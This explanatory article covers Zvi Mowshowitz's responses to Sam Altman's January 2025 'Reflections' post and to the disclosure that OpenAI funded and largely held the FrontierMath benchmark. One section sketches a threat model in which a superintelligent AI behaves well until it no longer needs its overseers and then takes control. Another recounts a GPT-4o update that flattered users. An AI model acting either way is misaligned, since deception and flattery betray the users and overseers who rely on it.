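# Zvi Mowshowitz on Sam Altman's "Reflections" and the FrontierMath funding disclosure, January 2025

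## Background: Mowshowitz, FrontierMath and the announcement of o3

In January 2025 the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz covered two events relevant to how far outsiders could trust OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to describe its own progress. Early that month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post titled "Reflections" that OpenAI knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He added that the company was turning to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. About two weeks later it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and held most of its problems and solutions. OpenAI had announced a record score on the test in December for its new model o3.

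### Mowshowitz and his newsletter

Mowshowitz, a former trader and former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which has dealt mostly with AI since early 2023. The newsletter centers on a numbered weekly roundup. He also writes separate posts on single subjects, such as a new model or a paper, and some of these form numbered series. His reply to "Reflections" belongs to a series on OpenAI as a company.

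Much of a typical Mowshowitz post consists of long, attributed quotations from social media posts, press articles and company documents. His own views appear in the comments between them, which run from one line to several paragraphs, but he often quotes a claim without saying whether he agrees. The people he discusses sometimes reply. In the comments under *AI #96*, the roundup titled "o3 But Not Yet For Thee", one of them said more about a test question of theirs that he had discussed, which asks for an integer whose square lies between 15 and 30.

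In his coverage of OpenAI, Mowshowitz often returns to the events of November 2023, which he calls the "Battle of the Board". On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. OpenAI then agreed to take Altman back under a new board. Of the directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat.

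### How a benchmark works, and how it can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Developers and outsiders use it to compare AI models by the share of tasks each gets right. By late 2024 the usual mathematics benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported that these models correctly answered 98% of the mathematics questions in MMLU, a common test. Companies also spend millions on tuning models for standard benchmarks because high scores are good marketing, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*.

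Language models are trained on a large amount of text, much of it from the internet. If that text includes a test's questions and answers, a model may reproduce a solution from it, and its score will then overstate its ability. Researchers call this contamination. Fortune (2025) gave it as the reason FrontierMath's "new and unpublished" problems are important.

Keeping problems off the internet helps prevent a model from being trained on them by accident, but it does little about a developer who has a copy. Even without training on the problems, the developer can test successive versions of a model on them and keep whichever does best, a practice known as hill-climbing. The usual protection is a holdout set, a group of problems whose solutions, and sometimes whose statements, the testers keep from the developer. If a model does much worse on the holdout set than on comparable problems the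 developer could see, there are grounds for suspicion.

Scores also depend on how the testers run the model, including how much computation it uses while answering each problem (test-time compute). A reasoning model such as o3 writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it can attempt the same problem many times and submit its most common answer. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reports that o3's score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when the organisers increased the number of samples per puzzle from 6 to 1,024, which took about 172 times the compute.

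A model runs inside a scaffold, which includes the prompts, the tools (such as a Python interpreter), the limits and the number of attempts. The scaffold's effect can be even larger. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by a former Olympiad medallist from Hungary, compares two figures from early 2025 for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3. OpenAI reported over 32% on FrontierMath with a Python tool, while the benchmark's makers got 11% with their scaffold. One of the makers explained in the comments that OpenAI had let the model reason for drastically longer than ordinary users could.

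### FrontierMath in November 2024

Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts progress in AI, developed FrontierMath. According to Scientific American, it hired Elliot Glazer, who had just finished a doctorate in mathematics, for the project in September 2024. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath on 8 November. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of original problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. The problems typically take a specialist hours or days to solve.

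Every problem has an answer that a program can check: an exact integer, or an object such as a matrix or a symbolic expression. One of the published samples asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with certain properties. A script compares the submitted answer with the known one, and nobody reads the reasoning. The answers are large or complicated to stop models from guessing, and reviewers checked that a solver who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of getting the right one. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20 problems. That seems to have been a considerable underestimate, since Epoch AI released an update in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of problems.

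Epoch AI tested six models on FrontierMath, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. None solved more than 2% of the problems, even with ample time to think and a Python environment for testing ideas.

The opinions of famous mathematicians did much for the test's reputation. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, thought the problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had no idea how to solve the ones he looked at. Both men had seen only research-level problems, which were a minority of the set, but many readers had assumed the whole set was that hard. Glazer later said that roughly 25% of the problems were in Tier 1, at the level of strong undergraduates or the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO, the annual contest for school students); 50% were in Tier 2, which needs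 serious graduate-level background; and 25% were in Tier 3, which consists of research problems.

Outsiders had little evidence to correct that impression. They could inspect five sample problems, and the first contained a faulty definition that apparently no one reported for four months. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, whose writer eventually reported the error, takes the delay as a sign that few mathematicians had studied even the public examples closely. The problem's author conceded the mistake but thought readers could work out the intended meaning from the context.

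Readers also took "unpublished" to mean that no AI company could see the problems, and nothing in the November announcement suggested otherwise. OpenAI had commissioned the work and had access to most of it. Epoch AI explained in January, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that it could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission.

### The announcement of 20 December

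OpenAI presented o3 in a livestream on the last day of a twelve-day series of announcements but did not release the model. *Live blog* (Willison, 2024) reports that Altman invited safety researchers to apply for early access and planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. In the meantime, the public had only results from OpenAI and the few outsiders it had given access. The organisers of ARC-AGI had verified o3's score on their benchmark themselves, but nobody appeared in the livestream to confirm its FrontierMath score.

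o3 scored 96.7% on AIME, an American competition exam, and 87.7% on a set of doctoral-level science questions, and its rating on the programming site Codeforces was higher than that of OpenAI's own chief scientist. Mark Chen, who led research at the company, then presented FrontierMath as the toughest mathematical benchmark of the day. He said that every available model scored below 2%, while o3 "in aggressive test time settings" got over 25%, according to Coconote's machine transcript, *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*. The exact figures on OpenAI's chart were 25.2% for o3 and 2.0% for the previous best, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

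Chen did not say what the aggressive settings were, and it was also unclear what the two shades of blue in o3's bar on the chart meant. The darker part ended at about 7%. Zach Stein-Perlman's summary post *o3*, on the forum LessWrong, says the 7% is "presumably" the score for a single attempt and so the figure most comparable with the old record. OpenAI's earlier charts for o1, the predecessor of o3, support that guess, where solid bars stood for one attempt and shaded bars for a majority vote among 64. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* instead says the dark bar stands for about 6 tries at each problem and the light bar for about 1,000.

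Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI described 25.2% as o3's score on the first attempt. This need not contradict the other accounts, because a system that votes among hundreds of its own drafts still submits one answer. But the jump from 2.0% to 25.2% is hard to interpret, because Epoch AI had tested the older models in its own scaffold, while OpenAI tested o3 with an undisclosed amount of compute. Some unknown part of the twelvefold gain came from using more compute on each problem. Stein-Perlman noticed the gap and still concluded that the 25% was "for real".

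### First reactions

The people who had built the test were also surprised. Besiroglu's median forecast had been that AI would reach 25% at the end of 2025, a year later than it did. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Glazer, asked for his opinion the day after the livestream, was shocked too and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and easily win gold. That inference was natural if a quarter of FrontierMath was at Olympiad level and the rest was harder, but Olympiad juries mark written proofs, whereas FrontierMath's script checks only a final answer. Mainly for this reason, the post's writer came to think that both he and Glazer had read too much into the score.

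One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post calculated from published percentages that the set held about 290 problems, of which o3 had solved around 73. Another noticed that o3's 25% score closely matched the share of problems in Tier 1 and suspected that it had solved only the easy ones. Glazer had already addressed this on 21 December, saying that o3 had solved problems in all three tiers, though it probably still struggled with the hardest problems in Tier 3. By then Epoch AI was recruiting mathematicians for a more difficult Tier 4.

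In *o3, Oh My*, published on 30 December, Zvi Mowshowitz treated the FrontierMath result as genuine and noted that many people had thought weeks earlier that such a score was a year or more away. Near the top of the post, he reproduced a thread in which Nat McAleese of OpenAI described FrontierMath as "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated" and its problems as held out, and he questioned neither description.

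Mowshowitz did question parts of the announcement. When OpenAI staff advertised a gap of only three months between o1 and o3, he objected that the company had finished safety testing o1-preview before showing it but was only now starting on o3, and he put the true interval nearer four or five months. He also discussed a contamination dispute over ARC-AGI, where OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought this undermined the result. Mowshowitz disagreed, since any developer would use good data that was openly available, and he saw the real complaint as the charge that OpenAI had made its results look more impressive than they were. This was the right worry, but he applied it to ARC-AGI, where the facts were already public, rather than to FrontierMath. A reader's comment under the post came closer to identifying the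 problem with FrontierMath. It called the score "crazy impressive" but allowed that o3 might have reached 25.2% in some fluky way that would not carry over to other problems, and added, "I've heard mutterings".

Mowshowitz had mixed views on OpenAI's approach to safety. He thanked the company for opening its safety tests to outside researchers and urged people to apply. He thought releasing o3-mini before o3 was the best form of iterative deployment, OpenAI's policy of gradually releasing stronger systems and learning about safety from their use. But he thought the company should have been testing o3 during training. He was more than 90% sure that the training had been safe in practice and would accept a claim of 99% confidence, but not 99.9%.

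Some people at or near OpenAI were meanwhile talking about AGI. A member of its preparedness team wrote that o3 was AGI, then deleted the post, and D'Angelo, who was still on the board, marvelled that the stock market was not "pricing in AGI". According to Coconote's transcript, nobody in the livestream had called o3 AGI, and the term came up only in the name of the ARC benchmark and in a remark about the mission of the foundation behind it. Mowshowitz thought o3 "almost certainly" fell short of AGI, because its strength lay in fields like coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and training is easiest. He found it plausible that o3 had reached that level in coding, which he considered the most important skill. As another reason for doubting that o3 was AGI overall, he argued that OpenAI would be talking about it very differently if it believed it had built AGI.

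## Altman's "Reflections" and Mowshowitz's reply, early January 2025

Altman published "Reflections" on his personal blog on 5 January, sixteen days after the o3 livestream. OpenAI's publicity staff had proposed a Bloomberg interview in which he would review the previous two years and, in words quoted by Fast Company Middle East, "clarify a few things". The interview came out the same day, and at the end of the post Altman thanked the interviewer, Josh Tyrangiel, for "sort of prompting this". Mowshowitz replied to both in *OpenAI #10*.

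### What Altman claimed

In most of the post, Altman recalls OpenAI's history, including the launch of ChatGPT, its growth from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million, and the board's decision to fire him. He discusses AGI in only a few sentences near the end, where he writes that he is "now confident" OpenAI knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". He believes that in 2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, may join the workforce and materially change what companies produce. He says OpenAI is also starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, which he expects to speed up science and make the world much richer.

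Altman claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, not that it had already done so. Al-Sibai correctly reported in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI* that OpenAI had a roadmap but had not yet reached AGI. Other coverage was less careful. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported the interview under a headline saying that OpenAI's new model "passes AGI threshold", apparently because Altman had talked about the ARC-AGI puzzles.

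The post also gave no date for AGI. Its only forecast for a specific year was about agents, and Altman hedged it. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025) attributes a remark about superintelligence "in a few thousand days" to the post, but the remark comes from an essay Altman published the previous September. Altman was bolder in the interview. According to *Altman: Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's time* (Keegan, 2025), he predicted AGI within Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That prediction could fail even if OpenAI knew how to build AGI, for example if it could not get enough chips or electricity.

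The claim about method is hard to test, since Altman described neither the method nor the goal. The post opens with OpenAI's move to models capable of "complex reasoning", so he probably had o1 and o3 in mind. "Traditionally" presumably refers to the company's own definition of AGI, which Time gives as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". But in the interview Altman called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that some people would apply it to any of the five levels OpenAI uses to track its progress. He said many people would call an AI "AGI-ish" if they could hire it as a remote employee and it was a great software engineer. A company could build such an AI and still be far from building one that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

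### The dispute over the board crisis

Altman called his dismissal in November 2023 "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people", himself included, and wrote that many people had since helped build a stronger system of governance. Mowshowitz strongly disagreed that governance was stronger and suspected that Altman understood the reasons for his dismissal much better than he let on. Still, he thought the statement was about as good as anyone could expect from Altman. He had more praise for what Altman said in the interview about Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted for the dismissal. Toner had told staff during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission, and some people still mocked her for it. Altman said he disagreed with everything the old board had concluded and done but respected its conviction.

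Altman and Mowshowitz disagree most about the weekend after Altman's dismissal. Altman told Bloomberg that two directors called him on the Saturday about returning, and that he agreed on condition that the whole board resign, a demand he now regretted. He said the directors assured him throughout Sunday that his return was nearly settled, then announced that night that Emmett Shear was the new chief executive. Altman called this "real deception". Mowshowitz replied that Altman had left out the threats from his own side. Altman and his allies had set the board repeated public deadlines and made clear that OpenAI would collapse if the board missed them. By Mowshowitz's account, the directors could not meet those terms, so they appointed Shear as a stopgap. Shear was quite willing to help bring Altman back and stepped aside within days.

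Shear's conduct is decent evidence that the board still meant to reinstate Altman. But the directors could have meant to do that and also misled him on Sunday about how close a deal was, and Mowshowitz offers no evidence about what they said in those calls.

Mowshowitz has stronger evidence when he discusses Altman's explanation of why the board had found him not "consistently candid". Altman said he had had issues with "various board members" over what he saw as conflicts or other problematic behavior, and that they were "not happy" with the way he had tried to get them off the board. Mowshowitz noted the plural, which meant that Toner was not the only target. He thought this was the main cause of the crisis and that Altman had probably lied to directors about one another to engineer a majority. Altman admitted less than that, but it is still serious that a chief executive tried to remove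 several of the people whose job was to supervise him, in a way they objected to. Altman denied being "sneaky" and said that, because he was moving so fast, the board "did not understand the full picture".

Haste does not explain all of the directors' complaints. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Directors were also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, though he said he did not benefit from it. Mowshowitz found the explanation of the fund that Altman gave in the interview "at best rather disingenuous".

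The launch of ChatGPT is another example. Altman told Bloomberg that he had overruled staff who thought it wasn't ready, because he believed they had something they did not appreciate. He also said he had never presented it as likely to be "a huge deal". According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, Toner later testified that she first heard of the release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. It is odder that the board heard so little if Altman expected a lot from ChatGPT.

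Sworn testimony has since strengthened the complaint about candor. In a deposition, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo and had considered removing him for at least a year. Mowshowitz, covering the deposition in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* (November 2025), saw this as further evidence that the fight was mostly about lying and management and had little to do with AI safety. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former technology chief Mira Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Altman spoke of "misunderstandings" and said he "was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The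 jury found that Musk had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Fortune, 2026).

### Departures and the original pitch

By January 2025 many senior people had left OpenAI, some to start competitors. Altman put this down mostly to growth. Startups lose people each time they reach a new scale, he wrote, and the last two years had been "like a decade at a normal company". Mowshowitz agreed that some turnover was unavoidable, but objected that growth did not explain why those who left included almost all of the company's high-level safety researchers, up to co-founder level.

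Growth alone would not affect one kind of researcher more than others, so the pattern needs another explanation. Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gave part of an explanation at the 2026 trial. According to Piedmont Exedra, she testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that the company was dissolving its AGI Readiness team and disbanding its Superalignment team, both of which were preparing for far more capable AI. OpenAI gave the members a chance to find other jobs inside the company, but Campbell saw none in which she could do the work she wanted, so she left.

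Mowshowitz connected the departures to Altman's account of how OpenAI had recruited people. "The pitch was just come build AGI," Altman told Bloomberg. He said the idea was so heretical at the time that it put off 99% of people and left only talented, original thinkers. Mowshowitz accepted that this was a powerful pitch but accused Altman of trying to "rewrite history". He said leaked documents and many people's recollections showed that OpenAI had also told recruits that it would build AGI safely, that it was a nonprofit working for everyone's benefit, and that Google DeepMind could not be trusted to get there first. Many who later left said they had joined for those reasons.

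That charge fits the interview better than the post. In "Reflections" Altman wrote that the founders had wanted to build AGI and "make it broadly beneficial", which includes one of the promises, but he did not list safety as an aim. His later testimony also supports Mowshowitz's version of the pitch. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he told the court the founders started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI.

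### The argument over iterative deployment

Apart from a remark about the need to act "with great care", "Reflections" deals with safety in two sentences. Altman wrote that the best way to make an AI system safe was to release it gradually, so that society could adapt and the company could learn from experience. He also wanted OpenAI to lead the world in research on safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), guided by feedback from real use. In the interview, he said he expected serious problems with cybersecurity and biology in the short term and thought the long-term risks were real but hard to imagine precisely. He went further than in "Reflections" by saying that the "only way" to address them was "to ship product and learn".

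The case for the policy is stronger than that slogan suggests. A laboratory cannot foresee everything that hundreds of millions of people will do with a model, and some faults show up only in ordinary use. If each release is only a little stronger than the last, those faults should be small enough to repair, and developers can apply what they learn to the next model. Schools, employers, governments and security teams also get time to adjust. If a company worked in secret for years and then released something far more powerful, nobody outside would have had any practice with it. Safety researchers can also learn more by studying an existing model than by speculating about a hypothetical one.

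All this depends on AI improving gradually. In an interview at the New York Times DealBook Summit the month before, Altman had said he expected it to. According to The Verge Today, he said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and matter much less, and that there would then be "a long continuation" before superintelligence. He also said that many of the safety problems people worried about would not come "at the AGI moment". If he was right, society would have a good deal of experience with weaker systems before it faced the worst dangers.

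Mowshowitz accepted part of this case, guessing that iterative deployment had so far been better for safety than the alternative. But he thought that each release drives the race between companies forward, and that a series of small steps can keep people from noticing how far AI has advanced. His main objection was about future superintelligent systems, which he did not believe anyone could align "primarily by reacting to problems you observe in present systems".

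He did not explain why in the post, but the usual argument is that people can learn from a mistake only if they notice it and can still correct it. A system much more capable than its overseers might behave well until it no longer needed their approval. If it then took control, they could not fix the next version. A defender of OpenAI's policy can answer that weaker models would show clumsier forms of the same behavior first, when researchers could still study and correct it. That is plausible if capabilities grow smoothly, but much less so if the step to superintelligence is short. Mowshowitz expected a short step, or at least understood OpenAI to be predicting one.

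Both sides could cite a later episode as evidence. In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it. In a statement quoted in Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It had missed the fault before release but corrected it afterwards, as the policy intends. But Mowshowitz later cited GPT-4o as evidence that the market does not punish misalignment. According to the summary of *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in which he appeared, users grew attached to the flattering model and a loud group kept demanding its return. User feedback will not remove a fault that users enjoy, and in this case it seems to have helped cause one.

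Mowshowitz also doubted that OpenAI was serious about its own policy, and he thought its actions did too little to back up even Altman's brief words on safety. The story of the three GPT-4 enhancements supports him, because gradual release protects people only if someone checks each step. Murati's testimony also supports him. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, she testified that Altman had said a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review before deployment. Both cases predate Altman's dismissal, so they are weaker evidence about the company in 2025.

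### The AGI claim and the question of trust

Mowshowitz hardly disputed the claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. He took Altman's words as a statement of intent: "This is what they plan on doing." His paraphrase made the forecast firmer, with OpenAI predicting AI workers "in earnest" that year, AGI not long afterwards and superintelligence shortly after that. Altman had written "may" about the agents and had not said how far apart AGI and superintelligence would be. Mowshowitz added that OpenAI's people "think '4' is conservative", but he did not explain the number. Four years would fit Altman's prediction of AGI within Trump's term, but that is a guess.

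Others did dispute the technical claim. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host a podcast criticizing AI hype, called their 13 January episode "Sam Altman's Fever Dream". They regard talk of imminent AGI as marketing, and Altman did have a commercial reason to sound confident, since OpenAI needed enormous amounts of capital. That is a good reason not to take his word for it, though it does not show that he was wrong.

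*A Bear Case*, a forecast posted early in 2025, offers a more technical objection. It predicted that the training behind reasoning models would produce reliable tools for fixed kinds of task but would not generalize much beyond fields in which answers are easy to check. It also predicted that AI would probably beat FrontierMath by the end of the year. On this view, o3's score could be entirely real and still be little evidence of whether OpenAI was close to AGI. Mowshowitz had made a similar point about o3 in December.

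In his own closing argument, Mowshowitz supposes that Altman might be right. Altman had written that, given what its work might lead to, OpenAI "cannot be a normal company", but Mowshowitz observed that Altman was trying to turn it into one. OpenAI was then planning to restructure its for-profit business, and it completed the conversion in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mowshowitz asked why anyone should trust that structure in the situation Altman described and, if the public was supposed to trust Altman personally, what he had done to earn that trust.

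Altman's post gives a partial answer: the founders had not known they would have to build a product company or would need "such a crazy amount of capital". That explains why OpenAI wanted a structure that investors would accept, but not who could stop the company if its leaders made a dangerous decision. The old board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but when it did, he was back within days. Mowshowitz's doubts about Altman were also more qualified than his last question suggests. In his November 2025 post, he wrote that Altman had a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even by the standards of his peers, but that he would not want to replace him with a generic executive.

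### Altman's message of 20 January

Over the next two weeks, excitement about OpenAI grew until some people on X believed it had already built AGI in secret. Vague teasers from employees encouraged them, as did a post by the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train their successors. Branwen suggested that OpenAI might have crossed a threshold after which a model called o4 or o5 could automate AI research. On 17 January the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown tried to calm the excitement, writing that there were good reasons for optimism but that "plenty of unsolved research problems remain". His statement is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of "Reflections", in which OpenAI already knew everything it needed to build AGI and only had to carry out the work.

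Altman was still making large promises in private. A few days before Trump's inauguration, he told the president-elect in a 25-minute phone call that the industry would achieve AGI during the new administration, according to three people familiar with the call (The Japan Times, 2025). But on 20 January, the day of the inauguration, he wrote on X that "Twitter hype is out of control again". He said OpenAI was not going to deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it". Nolan reported that he also said the company had some "cool stuff" coming, but told his followers to cut their expectations "100x".

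## The FrontierMath disclosure and Mowshowitz's judgement, 18–23 January 2025

On 18 January, two days before Altman told his followers to lower their expectations, a contractor for Epoch AI who went by Meemi wrote on LessWrong that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath. Epoch AI had already posted a fifth version of its paper on 20 December, the day of the o3 livestream, with a footnote thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", The Decoder reported. But "support" could have meant advice or computing time, and nothing in the footnote indicated that OpenAI could see the problems.

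Mowshowitz reprinted Meemi's post in *AI #100*, his roundup of 23 January. According to Meemi, Epoch AI had not disclosed OpenAI's funding to the mathematicians who wrote the problems, even after 20 December, and some of the paper's named authors also seemed unaware of it. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and was using them for validation (testing models during development). Meemi knew of no agreement preventing the company from training on them.

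Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, confirmed much of this in a reply. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing who funded the work, or that OpenAI had access to the data, until around the launch of o3. OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions. It had agreed not to train models on them, but only verbally. Besiroglu called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Within days Epoch AI gave more detail in a statement to Mowshowitz and on a clarification page on its website.

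### The terms of the deal

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them, according to Epoch AI's clarification page. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. (The investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.)

Epoch AI told Mowshowitz that it had delivered around 200 of the problems by early December 2024. The two organisations then agreed to turn 50 of the remaining 100 into a holdout set, and Epoch AI paused deliveries while they settled the arrangement. OpenAI would receive the statements of those 50 problems without the solutions, run its model on them and send the output to Epoch AI for grading. A test like this works best the first time, because once OpenAI has the statements, its mathematicians could in principle work out the answers.

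Epoch AI's accounts of the holdout set did not match. Besiroglu first wrote as if the set already existed, saying that it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". On 19 January Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing it, according to a running summary by bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user. Epoch AI then told Mowshowitz that it had finished about 70 of the last 100 problems but had not yet chosen the 50. Besiroglu may have had these finished problems in mind, which OpenAI had not seen. But Epoch AI had not tested o3 on any of them, and a reader of his first reply could easily have thought that an independent check was ready.

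The accounts of the contract also differ, but they can be reconciled. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from revealing its source of funding. The clarification page says the agreement did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Presumably the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but allowed it to disclose that it had a corporate sponsor, which fits Besiroglu's statement that Epoch AI told some mathematicians about funding from an unnamed laboratory. If so, the contract explains why contributors were not told the sponsor's name, but Epoch AI was responsible for not telling all of them that there was a sponsor.

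OpenAI also commissioned the harder Tier 4. According to the reference site Systems Analysis, OpenAI received 30 of the 50 problems and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI has since become more open about the relationship. As of November 2026, the benchmark's results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, carries a notice that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it, and Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists its contracts with OpenAI.

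### The contributors

The mathematicians had good reason to think the problems were private. Meemi recalled that Epoch AI had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or use Overleaf or Colab, online tools for writing papers and running code. Meanwhile, Epoch AI was giving the problems to one of the companies whose models the test was meant to measure.

Carina Hong, a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said that six people who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath told her they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. According to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, most of the six were not sure they would have taken part if they had known. Mikhail Samin, one of the sharpest critics on LessWrong, said this might be because some mathematicians distrusted OpenAI, or did not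 want to help make AI more capable because they feared it could become an existential threat. He told Epoch AI that it had misled the mathematicians about the nature of their work.

Other contributors reacted differently. Mowshowitz reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wrote one of the problems, had a good experience and did not feel misled. Lionel Levine, a contributor who researches AI safety, had read "between the lines" that the project had an industry sponsor and considered OpenAI an obvious guess. He had worried enough about contributing to AI progress to draft an email withdrawing from the project, but he never sent it and afterwards thought that staying had been the right decision.

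Epoch AI itself conceded that many contributors had been unaware of the details. That is enough to establish the complaint, even though the six people who spoke to one critic and the two who spoke for themselves are a poor sample of more than 60 contributors. Litt's satisfaction does not answer the complaint, since people who would have refused the work lost the chance to do so. The complaint holds regardless of what OpenAI did with the problems.

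Jason Rute, a researcher on AI and theorem proving, thought people were "way too hard" on Epoch AI, though he agreed that it had made a huge mistake. On the discussion board for users of Lean, a program that checks proofs, he pointed out that most earlier benchmarks had been public, so any company could have trained on them (Lean community, *Zulip Chat Archive*, 2025). That is a fair defence of giving a developer access to a test, but a weaker one on disclosure, because the makers of a public benchmark do not lead anyone to believe it is secret.

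### Rival companies

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said that companies like xAI could not access FrontierMath because of Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI. Gary Marcus took this to mean that OpenAI had impressed the world with a test its competitors "can't even try". He then corrected himself, saying that competitors could try it but could not see the full set of problems and solutions, which still gave OpenAI "a large and unfair advantage".

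The corrected version fits the contract. Epoch AI had tested models from Google, Anthropic and xAI before o3 existed, and remained free to test new ones. A rival could learn its model's score from these tests, but it could not read the problems the model had failed, look for a pattern in the failures, or immediately try a different prompt. OpenAI could do all of this with the problems it held.

In a section of *AI #100* titled "We Had a Deal", Mowshowitz wrote that partial access was much better than full access, since there would be "a substantial holdout", but that it definitely gave OpenAI an advantage. He thought letting OpenAI run most of the test as often as it liked was very different from making it ask Epoch AI for a check. He was perhaps generous about the holdout, given that Epoch AI had just told him it had not chosen the holdout problems.

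The size of the advantage is debatable. In the comments on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post of 19 January, one reader argued that OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write a private test. The post's writer conceded that this would not have taken much longer. Google or xAI could have done the same. But private tests do not appear in public comparisons, and readers used FrontierMath to compare OpenAI with everyone else. Even a modest advantage on it was a reason for OpenAI to tell them about the arrangement when announcing the score.

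### How access can help without training

The verbal promise covered only training, and several critics thought this left out the larger problem. The LessWrong user Plex argued that if OpenAI was testing its models on FrontierMath during development, a promise not to train on it "doesn't address the vast majority of the concern". Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, could easily imagine researchers using the problems to check that successive versions were improving, which he thought might have much the same effect as training.

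Hill-climbing can start before a company trains its large model. Suppose a team has ten ideas for improving a model's reasoning. With its own copy of a hard test, it can train a small experimental model using each idea, test all ten, and spend its main budget on the most promising. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* argued that there would be no problem if Epoch AI ran a private test only on newly released models, but that a company that can run the test whenever it wants has a better tool for finding improvements.

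The post suggests a more specific use. A company may train a second model, called a process reward model, to grade the individual steps of a reasoning model's work. It then needs difficult problems with known solutions to test the grader, and FrontierMath could have supplied them. The post's writer did not claim that OpenAI had used FrontierMath this way.

This kind of testing can produce a model that really is better at mathematics, which is what Plex objected to, since some contributors had not wanted to speed up AI. It can also make the published score too high, because a company that picks the version with the highest score is partly picking the one that got lucky on those particular problems.

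An invented example shows how large the second effect might be. The version of FrontierMath that OpenAI used for o3 had 180 problems, according to Systems Analysis. (A score of 25.2% would be about 45 problems, fewer than the 73 that a LessWrong commenter had worked out in December.) In the example, a company has ten versions of a model, each of which would solve exactly 20% of an endless supply of such problems. On a set of 180, the standard error of each score is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 180), or about 3 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.54 standard errors above the true value. If the company reported only the best score, it would report 24.6% on average, 4.6 points too high.

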